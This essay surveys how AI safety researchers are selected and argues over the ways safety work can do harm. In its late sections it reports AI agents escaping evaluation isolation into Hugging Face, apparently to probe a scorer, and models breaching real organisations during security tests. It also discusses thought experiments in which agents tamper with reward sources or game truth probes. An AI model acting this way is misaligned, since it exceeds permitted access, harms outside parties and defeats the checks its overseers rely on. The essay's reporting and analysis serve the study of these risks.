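# Selecting and gatekeeping researchers in AI safety

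## How people enter AI safety research and who decides

AI safety research is work on keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including catastrophes that could kill or disempower very large numbers of people. Much of it is technical. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, evaluations researchers test models for dangerous abilities, and alignment researchers try to make a system pursue the aims its developers intended. Others in the field work on AI governance, which covers law, policy and company practice. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more able, whatever its effect on safety. It overlaps with safety research. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model on the ratings. This is an alignment technique, but it can also help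 a model learn more efficiently, according to *Could AI alignment research be bad? How?*, a question-and-answer page for newcomers.

People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI disagree about who should do safety work. Some hold that badly chosen or badly directed researchers do net harm, so newcomers should screen themselves or be screened by someone else. Others hold that the field needs many more people and that screening does more harm than good. They have argued largely on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and many of them run, fund or criticise the training programmes under debate. They disagree about gates, which are points at which someone decides whether a person or project goes ahead, such as a course, a fellowship, a grant, a job or a forum.

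The AI safety field is small. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents were doing technical safety work in September 2025 and another 500 were doing policy, governance and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. He put annual growth at 21% for technical staff and roughly 30% for the rest, but at those rates the field would have grown from 400 people to about 750 in three years, not 1,100. McAleese confirmed that he had included more organisations in the 2025 analysis, which probably explains much of the difference.

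The count is also rough because McAleese guessed each organisation's headcount from staff pages, LinkedIn and published output. An academic who works on technical safety objected, under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the analysis, that he had counted people at AI safety organisations and missed those who do the same work elsewhere, and McAleese agreed. There is some overcounting too. An employee of a Cambridge research centre that he credited with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of them belonged in the total. A LessWrong commenter noticed that McAleese kept revising his past figures upwards and suggested that the true technical number might be 50 to 100% higher. Even so, this is a field of one or two thousand people. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) looked at AI companies' staffing and estimated that the people focused on safety might fit on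 a single transatlantic flight.

### From a first course to a job

A physics graduate who can program and has read enough about AI to be worried can start without anyone's permission. She can work through free course material, join a reading group or spend a weekend at a hackathon. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), a forum post whose author collected rejection letters from more than twenty organisations, puts these activities on the lowest of four levels of readiness. The second level includes introductory courses, such as those of the training organisation BlueDot Impact, and short bootcamps such as ML4Good. Programme staff decide who gets in, and the entry standard is low. On the third level, she might apply to ARENA, a bootcamp in the engineering skills that safety research uses, or to SPAR, a part-time remote programme in which she would do a small project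 under a mentor.

The post's author placed programmes in these levels with the help of an AI model and admits that the placings are "somewhat vibes based". One reader thought it "wild" to put SPAR in the same box as ERA, which is full-time and paid. But the levels that reader described were much the same, rising from part-time unpaid programmes to competitive paid fellowships and then to an elite tier.

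MATS, a research fellowship that pairs selected newcomers with established AI safety researchers, is in that top tier, and more is public about its admissions than about any other programme's. For its ten-week autumn 2026 programme, MATS (2026) offered fellows $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. The mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and various nonprofits. In earlier cohorts, each mentor's group, or "stream", reviewed its own applicants, according to an unsigned 2026 overview of MATS's selection data. The summer 2026 cohort was the first with a central review, and *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), from the same unsigned analysis, describes the steps. A language model screened out applicants who clearly missed a minimum bar. Language models then scored the remaining applications against written rubrics.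 Applicants with high enough scores could apply to particular streams, which ranked them. Of 2,203 applicants, 804 reached the streams and 126 received offers. The language models' screening and scoring therefore eliminated nearly two-thirds of applicants before any stream had considered them, so whoever writes the rubrics has a good deal of power.

Applying can take a lot of work. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded 22 hours on a single MATS application that did not lead to an offer: 4 on the general form, 13 on forms for individual streams, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test.

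AI companies select outside safety researchers as well as their own staff. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a fellowship for outside safety researchers, with priority areas that include safety evaluation, robustness and severe misuse (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI therefore chooses some of the people who study the dangers of its technology, and which dangers they study.

After a fellowship, the physics graduate needs a salary. A hiring manager decides whether she gets a job at a nonprofit, university, government institute or AI company, and a grantmaker decides whether she gets funding to work independently. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes how Marius Hobbhahn went through several of these stages. He started a doctorate in machine learning with safety work in mind, and in 2022 he began safety research on the side with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. He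 then paused the doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023 and went on to found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He told Bergal that the grant had removed his worries about money and that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

Bergal works for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and she published these life stories to encourage more work of the kind she funds. She says she cherry-picked them to some extent, but they still show how much of the route into the field involves no formal application. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, says it was "extremely random" that he attended a small workshop that sped up his career. Adam Kaufman thinks he probably owes his job at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, to a conversation in a hot tub at a student retreat.

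Bergal's own team influences entry to the field at a stage applicants never see. It has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its grantees include MATS, BlueDot and many university groups, and how much it gives them helps determine how many places applicants can compete for.

Forum moderators are the last gatekeepers, because they act once someone has work to publish. *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive* is an outsider's complaint about losing a forum account while trying to post an idea about alignment, and it gives only the outsider's side of the dispute. Moderators can block someone only from their own forum, though. The outsider had also sent the idea to Hacker News, a technology site, and to other AI communities, and the complaint appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum.

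### A field without a licence

The other gatekeepers cannot forbid anyone to do the work either, because no state or professional body licenses AI safety researchers. Someone MATS turns down can still work alone, publish on a personal website or take a job at an AI company, quite possibly in capabilities research.

*The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* (2022), a LessWrong post by a student who was leaving Stanford to work on alignment, objected to the habit of telling people that they were an "X% researcher" and should stay only if X exceeded some cut-off. The student wrote that no other effective community did this. A commenter replied that plenty do, and gave medicine as an example: people with poor results in organic chemistry, low grades or a poor admission test score will not become doctors, and neither will medical graduates who can't find an internship. The commenter also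 cited academic careers and the army's selection of generals, and conceded that all of these filters work poorly. But the commenter argued that bad alignment work "can easily be very net negative", that most of it happens outside institutions with any well-defined filter, and that people should therefore improve their skills and also "self filter to some extent". Another participant agreed that filtering matters but had never been in a community that told people so bluntly that they might not be smart enough, and guessed that this made too many leave.

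Medicine has stakes similar to those of AI safety, but its way of selecting people is a weaker model for the field. Medical boards test candidates on knowledge that the profession broadly shares, and a bad doctor's errors tend to show up in patients. AI safety researchers still disagree about which lines of work help at all, and it may take years to discover that one was mistaken.

Medicine also has two kinds of hurdles, which the comment conflates. Grades and admission scores matter so much because medical schools have few places. A licensing exam has no quota, so everyone who passes may go on to practise. Those who fail may not, even where there is a shortage of doctors.

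### Scarcity and harm as grounds for rejection

A rule like the licensing examination makes sense for AI safety only if safety work can do damage. Work is net-negative if it leaves the world worse off than if it had not been done, counting what its author would have done instead.

The last clause of the definition matters. In an example with invented numbers, a researcher finds a way to detect deception in a model, which removes 3 units of risk but also helps developers train stronger models faster, which adds 5. If she would otherwise have taught school physics, with no effect on AI, her work is net-negative by 2 units. If she would otherwise have joined a capabilities team and added 10 units of risk there, the same work leaves the world 8 units better off. Even a harmless project can count as net-negative under this definition. One that removes 3 units is net-negative by 2 if it kept her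 from a project that would have removed 5. Nobody can measure such units in practice, but a selector who wants to prevent harm still has to guess what an applicant will do after a rejection as well as after an offer. Because the field requires no licence, a rejected applicant may do the same project without supervision.

A harm threshold is meant to exclude people whose work the selector expects to do harm, even when places are free. A capacity limit excludes people because places, money or mentors are scarce, whatever their expected effect. One way to tell which is at work is to ask who would get in if the programme's budget and supply of mentors doubled. The best of the rejected applicants would get in if capacity had been the limit, but a harm threshold would still exclude the people it was meant to stop.

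Most rejections in this field seem to come from capacity limits. In summer 2026 the streams at MATS thought 189 applicants good enough to rank; 126 got offers and the other 63 went on a waiting list. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, gives growth rates that point the same way. Applications from would-be fellows are growing 1.8-fold a year and applications from mentors 2.2-fold, while the number of researchers who end up at work in the field grows only 1.25-fold, according to Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*. (The programme's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025.)

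*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts rejected people into near misses, people who need more training, long shots and people who applied to the wrong track, and mentions visa and funding problems separately. It has no category for applicants who might do harm. This is weak evidence about what selectors think, because an organisation that considered an applicant dangerous would be unlikely to say so in a rejection letter. A programme may also reject long shots when it has places to spare, because it expects them to achieve nothing. A mentor can judge that an applicant would waste time without believing that they would do any harm.

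Supporters of gatekeeping want to prevent harm, so they would rather leave a place empty than give it to the wrong person. Fellowships reject thousands of people every year, but those rejections do not show that anyone has applied this rule.

### The forms a gate can take

Selectors can look at different things, and at different moments:

- *Self-selection*: newcomers decide for themselves whether they are fit for the work. It costs the programmes nothing and relies entirely on people's judgement of their own ability.
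- *A skill threshold*: applicants must show that they can do something, usually under time pressure. MATS has used a commercial coding test for this.
- *A test of understanding or motive*: selectors ask whether applicants can explain why AI might be dangerous, or why they want to work on it. The first form for MATS's summer 2026 cohort had applicants describe their motivation.
- *Review of projects*: a grantmaker or mentor judges the plan, more or less apart from the person. Some MATS streams have required a project proposal as part of the application.
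- *Moderation after the fact*: anyone may do the work, and moderators or readers' votes determine how many people see it.

A coding test doesn't indicate whether an applicant will one day publish something dangerous. A reviewer reading a research plan can at least ask about that risk. Moderators see the work when the author already has the result and can publish it elsewhere.

Kidd, who discloses a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder (someone who recruits, trains, funds or connects people so that more of them work on AI safety), would rely on later stages of selection. If outreach brings in many weak candidates, he writes, the field can keep high standards for research grants and for programmes such as ARENA and MATS, forums can adjust their moderation or how much readers' votes count, and funders can reduce grants as a last resort. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied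 to Kidd's post that this would fail because the people to be filtered out would by then feel entitled to the field's resources and would work to weaken the filters.

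## How safety research can make things worse

Whether AI safety needs to screen researchers to prevent harm depends on how their research could cause it. Poor work could do harm, for example if a weak result reassures people who ought to stay worried. Successful work could also do harm, and in those cases an able researcher may do more damage than a mediocre one. Admitting only strong applicants may therefore not prevent harm.

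### Techniques that make AI more useful

Suppose a safety researcher finds a way to get a model to do what people want. Customers like such models, so the developer earns more and attracts more investment. Rival companies respond by spending more. Dangerously capable systems then arrive sooner, and everyone who works on safety has less time to prepare.

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings. According to Nielsen (2025) in *ASI existential risk*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, earlier chatbots often produced offensive replies, and RLHF made ChatGPT far more polite. ChatGPT became one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products ever, and its success helped set off a race among AI companies.

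In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his own work on RLHF, which he did at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thinks researchers can't get far on the harder problems of alignment until someone has built the basic solution. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had no interest in the deeper ways such training might fail. More ambitious proposals also train AI on expensive human judgements. In one of them, debate, two AI systems argue and a human judges.

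As for the harms, Christiano argues that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people advancing AI, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was profitable. He also warns that if safety researchers hold a technique back, they create an overhang, in which people underestimate what AI can do and progress comes later but more abruptly. In a footnote added long afterwards, he guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by perhaps a few days.

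Oliver Habryka of LessWrong thought the effect was much bigger. In the comments on Christiano's post, he said ChatGPT had led to the equivalent of $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano called this unreasonable until Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200–500 billion. That made $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably agree.

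They also tried to estimate the effect in weeks. Christiano estimated that without ChatGPT's release, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the money that ChatGPT attracted to go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so by his estimate the technique brought AGI at least four to eight weeks closer. These figures are all guesses, but they narrow the dispute to whether RLHF made alignment substantially easier, which would justify losing a few weeks.

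Much then depends on whether ChatGPT would have become popular without RLHF. Christiano thinks it would have, because it was easy to use and most people didn't know how good language models already were. He thinks a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have caused a similar stir. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which outsiders guessed was trained without RLHF, and called it economically unviable because it behaved so badly. Another commenter noted that Bing's chatbot kept repeating itself, which older models without RLHF did not do, and suspected that Microsoft had trained it poorly. The Bing episode is weak evidence either way.

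A different commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work must have been neutral on balance. Christiano replied that in most of science and engineering, the main effect anyone has is to make things happen sooner, and that one has to weigh the harms of being early against the benefits. That seems right, but the benefit then depends on what safety researchers did with their head start, and Christiano admits he miscalculated here. He had expected techniques such as debate to start working on models about two orders of magnitude smaller than they did. The objection he finds most compelling is that safety researchers could have left RLHF to others for a few years and worked on something better suited to small models.

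Some later writers have been harsher. Nielsen concluded from the dispute that alignment techniques in general will speed up AI, because they keep each new generation of systems acceptable to customers, governments and the media. He also doubts that they make AI much safer. He thinks the basic danger is the power that advanced AI gives its users, and that armies or terrorists can train their own versions without the restraints. He believes many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. He wants researchers to ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens defences and institutions elsewhere.

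*What just happened?*, another later essay, describes how people bent the idea of alignment research towards boosting capabilities. Its author regrets strongly downvoting one of the few early forum posts about the field's relations with AI companies, a vote cast for fear that the community would alienate OpenAI. Kidd would rely on readers' votes as one of the later filters, but this vote went against a post that the voter now thinks deserved consideration.

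Selecting researchers for skill doesn't prevent this kind of harm. RLHF mattered commercially because Christiano and his colleagues were good at their jobs, and any sensible admissions test would have let them in. If they did harm, it came from their choice of topic, and that topic was hard to judge in advance. When Christiano and a colleague tried RLHF on a language model in mid-2017, the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up.

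### Solving the problems that everyone can see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, had often said he wanted more philosophers to work on alignment. But when he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to do that, he felt bad and couldn't say why. He later worked out an explanation, which he gives in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025).

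Some safety problems are legible, meaning that company leaders and policymakers can understand them and are unlikely to allow the deployment of an AI system while those problems remain unsolved. Others are illegible because they are obscure, hard to understand or commonly overlooked, so leaders may well deploy a system without solving them. When researchers solve a legible problem, they remove a reason to delay deployment, so it comes sooner and leaves less time to work on the illegible problems.

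As a hypothetical example, suppose companies will deploy a very powerful system as soon as researchers have solved every legible problem, which will take ten years at the present pace, while the illegible problems will take twelve. The world then spends two years with a powerful system with unsolved illegible problems. If new researchers cut the ten years to six, that dangerous period grows to six years, even if all their work is excellent. But suppose instead that companies will deploy in year six whatever happens. Without the new researchers, the legible problems would still be four years from a solution at deployment. With them, at least those problems are solved by then, and deployment comes no sooner.

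So the argument depends on whether open problems delay deployment. A commenter on Dai's post doubted that they do, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself MechaHitler. Another thought competitive pressure would lead companies to deploy a system even if someone showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai responded by limiting the argument to safety problems that are likely to delay deployment. This answers the objection, but the argument then applies to fewer problems. His examples are Grok's political leanings at xAI and, at most other companies, models that say they want to wipe out humanity or that help terrorists build biological weapons.

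Dai was more reluctant to give examples of illegible problems, since most readers would not recognise them as real. He later listed some in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025). They include the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking safety seriously, the likelihood that AI will favour attack over defence, and the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research. A commenter on the first post suspected that many problems on any such list are neglected for good reason, and that Dai might draw scarce talent away from urgent work into "fruitless navel-gazing". The commenter also thought people could leave most of the philosophical questions until after they had built an AGI, as long as it let them correct it.

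Researchers who work on the faults of today's models may also disagree with how Dai classifies problems. One commenter, who mostly agreed with Dai, suggested that these researchers see many problems that executives don't yet understand, expect those problems to become obvious as AI improves, and want to have solutions ready by then. If so, they are already working on illegible problems. Another commenter was less worried about lost time than about side effects, and thought that progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse, citing RLHF as the central case.

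Dai likens work on highly legible problems to capabilities research, which many people in the field regard as close to the worst thing a person can do. A commenter hated that attitude, arguing that it scares people away from thinking about alignment in new and concrete ways and has almost certainly held back neglected ideas more than it has slowed AI. Someone else had the opposite impression, that capabilities had advanced more than opportunities had been missed, but conceded that the question would be hard to study without bias.

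Dai was worried about Carlsmith's choice of topic, not his ability, and the right topic changes over time. Dai thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, but that once someone has done this, further work on a solution can become harmful if other illegible problems remain. Researchers should then move on, even though their careers and institutions give them reasons to stay. An admissions committee cannot check whether an applicant will do that years later, but a funder who reviews projects regularly has a better chance of doing so.

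### Results that reassure too much

Dai is concerned with problems that researchers really have solved. A weak result can also do harm, because people believe it solved a problem when it didn't. For example, a researcher might report that her method removes a dangerous behaviour when she has shown this only in the conditions she tested. A developer or regulator might then treat the problem as solved and allow a release that they would otherwise have delayed.

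A thought experiment in the comments on Christiano's post shows how an honest result can mislead. Alice trains an AI agent in an environment that contains the source of its rewards, and the agent learns to tamper with that source. She adds a penalty that applies whenever a simple search finds that the agent could easily reach the source's inner workings, and the tampering stops. Bob thinks a more capable agent would explore its surroundings innocently, learn how they work, and become able to carry out plans it had never tried, all without doing anything that the penalty system would detect as dangerous. Alice's report on her own agent is correct, but a company would be making a mistake if it relied on her method for the more capable agent.

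Another commenter proposed a thought experiment about a truth probe, a tool that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model is being truthful. If developers reward a model for scoring well on the probe, its score will rise. The commenter imagined a second model that learned to copy the first one's answers almost perfectly but was never trained against the probe, and expected the copy to score lower. If so, part of the first model's high score comes from the training and isn't evidence that its answers are true. A researcher who reported that score as evidence of honesty would mislead both herself and her readers.

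RLHF is open to the same complaint. Raters reward answers that look good to them, so the training can remove visibly bad behaviour and leave behaviour that only looks fine. Christiano accepts this but replies that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, or have stronger overseers check what a weak overseer approved. He adds that developers without RLHF would have used some cruder trick to remove the same visible faults, so people would have been reassured anyway. This last argument is good where an easy substitute exists, as one did for making chatbots polite. It is less convincing for a claim such as "our probe can detect deception", which a company could not have made if nobody had published the probe.

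This mechanism depends on skill more than the first two do. A competent experimenter keeps a measure out of training if she means to use it as evidence later, and tests her method on cases unlike those that inspired it. A selector can look for these habits. But other people decide how to use a result, and a press release can misrepresent a careful paper. A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* thought that safety-washing, the practice of looking safe for the sake of reputation, was "all over the place". The commenter also listed tyranny, mass unemployment and terrorism among the dangers that would remain even if companies achieved "alignment" in the weak sense of models that reliably follow instructions.

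### Safety work inside AI companies

Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, combines several of these worries into a case against taking a safety job at a leading developer such as DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. He thinks safety researchers there can't catch up with colleagues who keep making the models larger and connecting them to more things. He also argues that the safety researchers' techniques help the company turn models into products. Colleagues who hear about a dangerous capability may feel inspired to build it, and managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to work they didn't agree to do. The company also points to its safety team when it recruits idealists, lobbies politicians and sells to customers.

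A critic replied that some of these points make the jobs less valuable without making them harmful. If safety research can't keep up, its benefit shrinks towards zero, but it does harm only if it has some other bad effect. The critic also thought that Ellen's argument, if sound, would imply that AI companies should invest less in safety. The critic couldn't rule that out, but would want far stronger arguments before taking it seriously.

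Ellen responded by separating a company's actual safety from its perceived safety. Investors, customers and regulators restrain a company only when they think it is dangerous. If a safety team greatly improves the company's reputation but barely improves its systems, outsiders relax more than they should, and the company goes on to build something worse. The critic accepted the reasoning but doubted the premise. Imperfect control methods might hold long enough to get useful safety research out of AI systems. Outsiders probably can't tell a good safety team from a mediocre one, so weaker staff would do little harm to the company's reputation. And a team that monitors a model's capabilities well might find something alarming and make the company look less safe.

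The reply about investing less in safety shows how much Ellen's argument depends on his first claim, that nobody can make general-purpose AI safe while companies scale it up at anything like the current rate. It doesn't refute him, because he can accept the implication and comes close to doing so. If his claim is true, safety teams offer almost nothing except reputation. Otherwise they may reduce real risk, which one would have to weigh against their effect on reputation, and nobody in the exchange had a way to measure either.

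80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a stake in the question because it advertises jobs at these companies, also disagreed with Ellen. It thinks working at a leading AI company can be the best step for some of its readers, even in roles unrelated to safety. It had removed one listing he complained about, for a software engineering job that looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement, but it kept most of the others.

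Another commenter on the post defended taking such jobs, arguing that the company will fill the vacancy anyway, probably with someone who cares less about safety, and that colleagues' beliefs tend to converge. The commenter would even encourage safety-minded people to take capabilities jobs, since managers find it easier to dismiss a warning from the safety department than from a worried engineer. Ellen thought this reasoning focused too much on individuals. One person who declines a job changes little, but if careers advisers and the wider safety community stopped recommending these companies, many people would learn that something was wrong.

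He added that he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join the companies. He sees an applicant's ability and sincerity as part of the problem because they make the safety team more convincing. Someone who shared his view would want to stop good candidates from applying to AI companies, rather than raise the admissions bar.

### Findings that help the wrong people

An information hazard is true information whose spread can cause or enable harm. A researcher who finds a weakness and warns people about it also tells attackers that it exists and perhaps how to exploit it.

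Very little information may be enough to lead others to a dangerous design. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. Taylor gave no design, but after McPhee published the remark in a book, at least two people produced plausible designs of their own. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built such a bomb, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get.

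AI safety researchers face a version of this when they build small demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Christiano is particularly keen on such demonstrations, for instance an agent that cooperates until it can seize control of its own reward. A commenter objected that the most informative demonstration would get its abilities from the same sources as a future lethal system, so building it would advance capabilities.

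The best reply is that people can't guard against a danger they haven't heard of. Nielsen also describes biologists who realised that mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, might get past the immune defences of many species. Some of them had been working towards mirror life themselves. They explained the danger in the journal *Science* and publicly gave up the work. The article informed potential attackers, but it also warned well-meaning colleagues, who were much more likely to be doing the research. An experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt is harder to classify. For a few hundred dollars, he retrained an openly available AI model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents. Governments needed to know how easily a model's safeguards can be removed, but the same information would be useful to a terrorist.

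Whether safety research causes harm depends most on the researcher's judgement, and then on the topic. A researcher who studies biological weapons or hacking will come across more dangerous findings than one who studies fairness in lending. Technical skill increases the danger, since weak researchers seldom discover anything that others could misuse. Selectors could ask applicants how they would handle a dangerous finding, or someone could review the work before it is published.

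### When the test itself does the damage

In July 2026, safety testing did harm before anyone had published a result. AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after their isolation failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

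Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Malicious software from one of the models ran on outside computers.

Developers run tests like these to find out how dangerous a model is before other people get access to it. They need to know if a model can break into a real company, so the tests are still worth running despite the accidents. But established teams at two of the best-funded companies in the field ran these evaluations, so a higher bar for newcomers would not have prevented the accidents. Secure engineering and caution about when to start a test might have, and both depend as much on how an organisation works as on whom it hires.

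### Arguments that lose the audience

People who worry about AI can also do harm by arguing badly in public. Readers who spot an exaggeration or a hole in the reasoning may dismiss the whole subject and ignore better arguments later. Nielsen, who takes the risk seriously, finds much of the writing about it bombastic or alarmist, and thinks it reminds people of earlier panics such as the one over the Y2K bug. He also blames the focus on machines that escape human control. People who find that scenario far-fetched may dismiss every other catastrophic risk from AI too.

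Careful writers can also fail to persuade readers. Dai deliberately left examples out of his post on illegible problems because he expected readers to get stuck on whether a particular example was real. One commenter, who claimed to be easier to persuade than a typical decision-maker, said their cynical side read the post as navel-gazers declaring navel-gazing essential. They asked for concrete cases, and Dai posted a list a few days later.

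Nobody knows how much damage bad arguments do. Nielsen gives other reasons why people dismiss the risk: the idea is strange, mass death is unpleasant to think about, and people can make a lot of money from AI in the meantime. Some of those who scoffed at a clumsy article would have scoffed at a good one too. Keeping quiet also does harm, because politicians won't act on a danger that nobody has described to them.

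Good judgement and clear writing help in public advocacy, but a coding test measures neither, and an excellent engineer may be a terrible advocate. Fellowship selection also has little influence on public argument, because anyone can write a post or talk to a journalist without being selected for a fellowship.

### Weak work and other people's time

Finally, weak research uses up experienced people's time, which is scarce in a field this small. Someone has to read a weak paper to find out that it is weak, and a mentor who spends an afternoon on a hopeless project can't spend it on a promising one.

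The way the field publishes leaves much of the checking to readers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their work entirely among people who share its ideology. Machine learning as a whole has largely moved from journals to preprints, which appear before peer review. Safety researchers have a further reason to hurry. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect AGI within two years may feel they can't spend time writing.

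A safety researcher at an AI company offered to look at Ellen's long outline of why AGI may be impossible to control, but said they were low on energy and asked him to remind them later. He did, and never heard back. He concluded that people at these companies are too busy. The same thing would have happened even if the outline's argument was good, and every weak draft these researchers receive makes it more likely that a good one gets no reply.

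Skill matters directly here, so selecting people can help. But the harm comes from a shortage of mentors and readers, and it would shrink if there were more of them. It is a reason to limit the number of places, but a poor reason to turn someone away when a mentor is free. Many people also learn to do better projects by first doing weak ones. Selection also takes up some of the same scarce time, since the mentors' groups at MATS still have to rank the applicants who pass the language models' screening.

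## The case for a high bar

The belief that very few people are fit to work on AI safety is nearly as old as the field. In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hoped to build a "seed AI", a program that would keep improving its own code until it was far more intelligent than people. He wrote a page called "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer" for would-be recruits. The blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes from it in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) and dates it to 2003, when Yudkowsky was 24.

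Yudkowsky thought he could separate some tasks from the deep problems of AI and give them to any good programmer. For these he wanted programming ability, experience and steady output, and he thought some knowledge of cognitive science would help. He warned of tight competition for what might be "a limited number of slots for nongeniuses". He was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", though he wouldn't rule someone out forever for having one. He set a much higher bar for the central work. One reader recalled several pages explaining that even the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. Yudkowsky admitted that he had written much of the page "for the express purpose of scaring people away", and he expected the people he eventually hired to need only a hint of what it contained.

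The page scared away some people the institute would have wanted. In LessWrong discussions years later, several readers said it had made them think they had nothing to offer, and one had only recently applied, after hearing otherwise. Yudkowsky answered that he had been describing "the Final Programming Team of the End of the World", and that other jobs at the institute required much less. Its later *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* was much broader, inviting fellows to edit a wiki, make videos, write academic papers or do research on "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". The institute was willing to admit many more people where it thought mistakes would do little damage. When Kaufman asked about the old page in 2017, Yudkowsky compared it to a scientist's early paper and said he wouldn't write it the same way now but wasn't retracting it.

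His reasons for wanting so few people are clearer in the transcript of a 2013 strategy conversation (MIRI, 2014). Yudkowsky said he was trying to gather people who would do the research themselves, more than people who would influence somebody else's project. He had little hope of handing a careless project results decades later that would make its AI safe. An AI that rewrites itself could make one bad change that permanently warps its goals, and tests on a weaker version might reveal little about a superintelligent one. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" to work on both the technical problems and strategy, and had found that the technical problems attracted them more easily.

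Two of the visitors disagreed. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, thought Muehlhauser's talk of intelligence was too simple, because people have different skills and mathematicians may not have the best ones for this work. He also doubted that safety had to be there from the first line of code, and argued that the more technical safety research people did, the later in development they could add safety. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked about a vision system that Google might build with statistical learning, and doubted that an AI containing such a part would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky was mostly comfortable with parts that only interpret the world, but he worried about parts that choose actions or rewrite the system.

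This is a disagreement about engineering, but it affects how many people the field can use. A small, extraordinarily careful team makes sense if one flaw in the design ruins everything, but the field can use many more people if researchers can develop safety techniques separately and add them to systems that others build. Large companies did go on to build the leading AI systems, and most safety researchers now study those systems or try to improve them. Few are on anything like Yudkowsky's final programming team, so people who want a high bar today need other arguments.

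### A few people may do most of the good

The first argument is that research output is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for most of the total. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, one of whom produces 1,000 units of research while the others produce 1 each. The total is 1,099, so dropping 50 of the ordinary researchers loses about 5% of it. If the top researcher produces only 3 units, the total is 102, and dropping the same 50 people loses about 49%. In the first case, dropping them would be worthwhile if it saved the top researcher enough time to produce over 5% more.

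A LessWrong commenter argued that an army should filter hard if an exceptional general is 1,000 times as valuable as a good one, but has much less reason to if the exceptional general is three times as valuable. The commenter added that filtering is the only option when nobody can teach the skill. Experts can write down some of what they know, but the most important part is often hard to pass on. In the commenter's view, the field still had no second Yudkowsky despite all that Yudkowsky had written on how to think.

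Another participant asked how anyone would recognise a second Yudkowsky. The suggested signs were writing ability and recognition by Yudkowsky himself. Someone else pointed out that large armies select their generals for loyalty anyway.

The arithmetic above assumes that selectors know who the star is. If they pick 50 of the 100 at random, they lose the star half the time and 50% of the total on average. Even a selector with a 90% chance of keeping the star loses about 14% of the total on average, about three times as much as a selector who always keeps the star.

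So when talent is hard to spot early, heavy tails on their own are a reason to let more people in. A random newcomer from this pool is worth about 11 units on average, although 99 out of 100 will be worth 1. If admitting people uses no resources, the field should admit as many as it can and see who does well. Kidd draws a similar conclusion in *AI safety undervalues founders*, arguing that if good ideas are scarce, funders should make many bets and expect a few to succeed.

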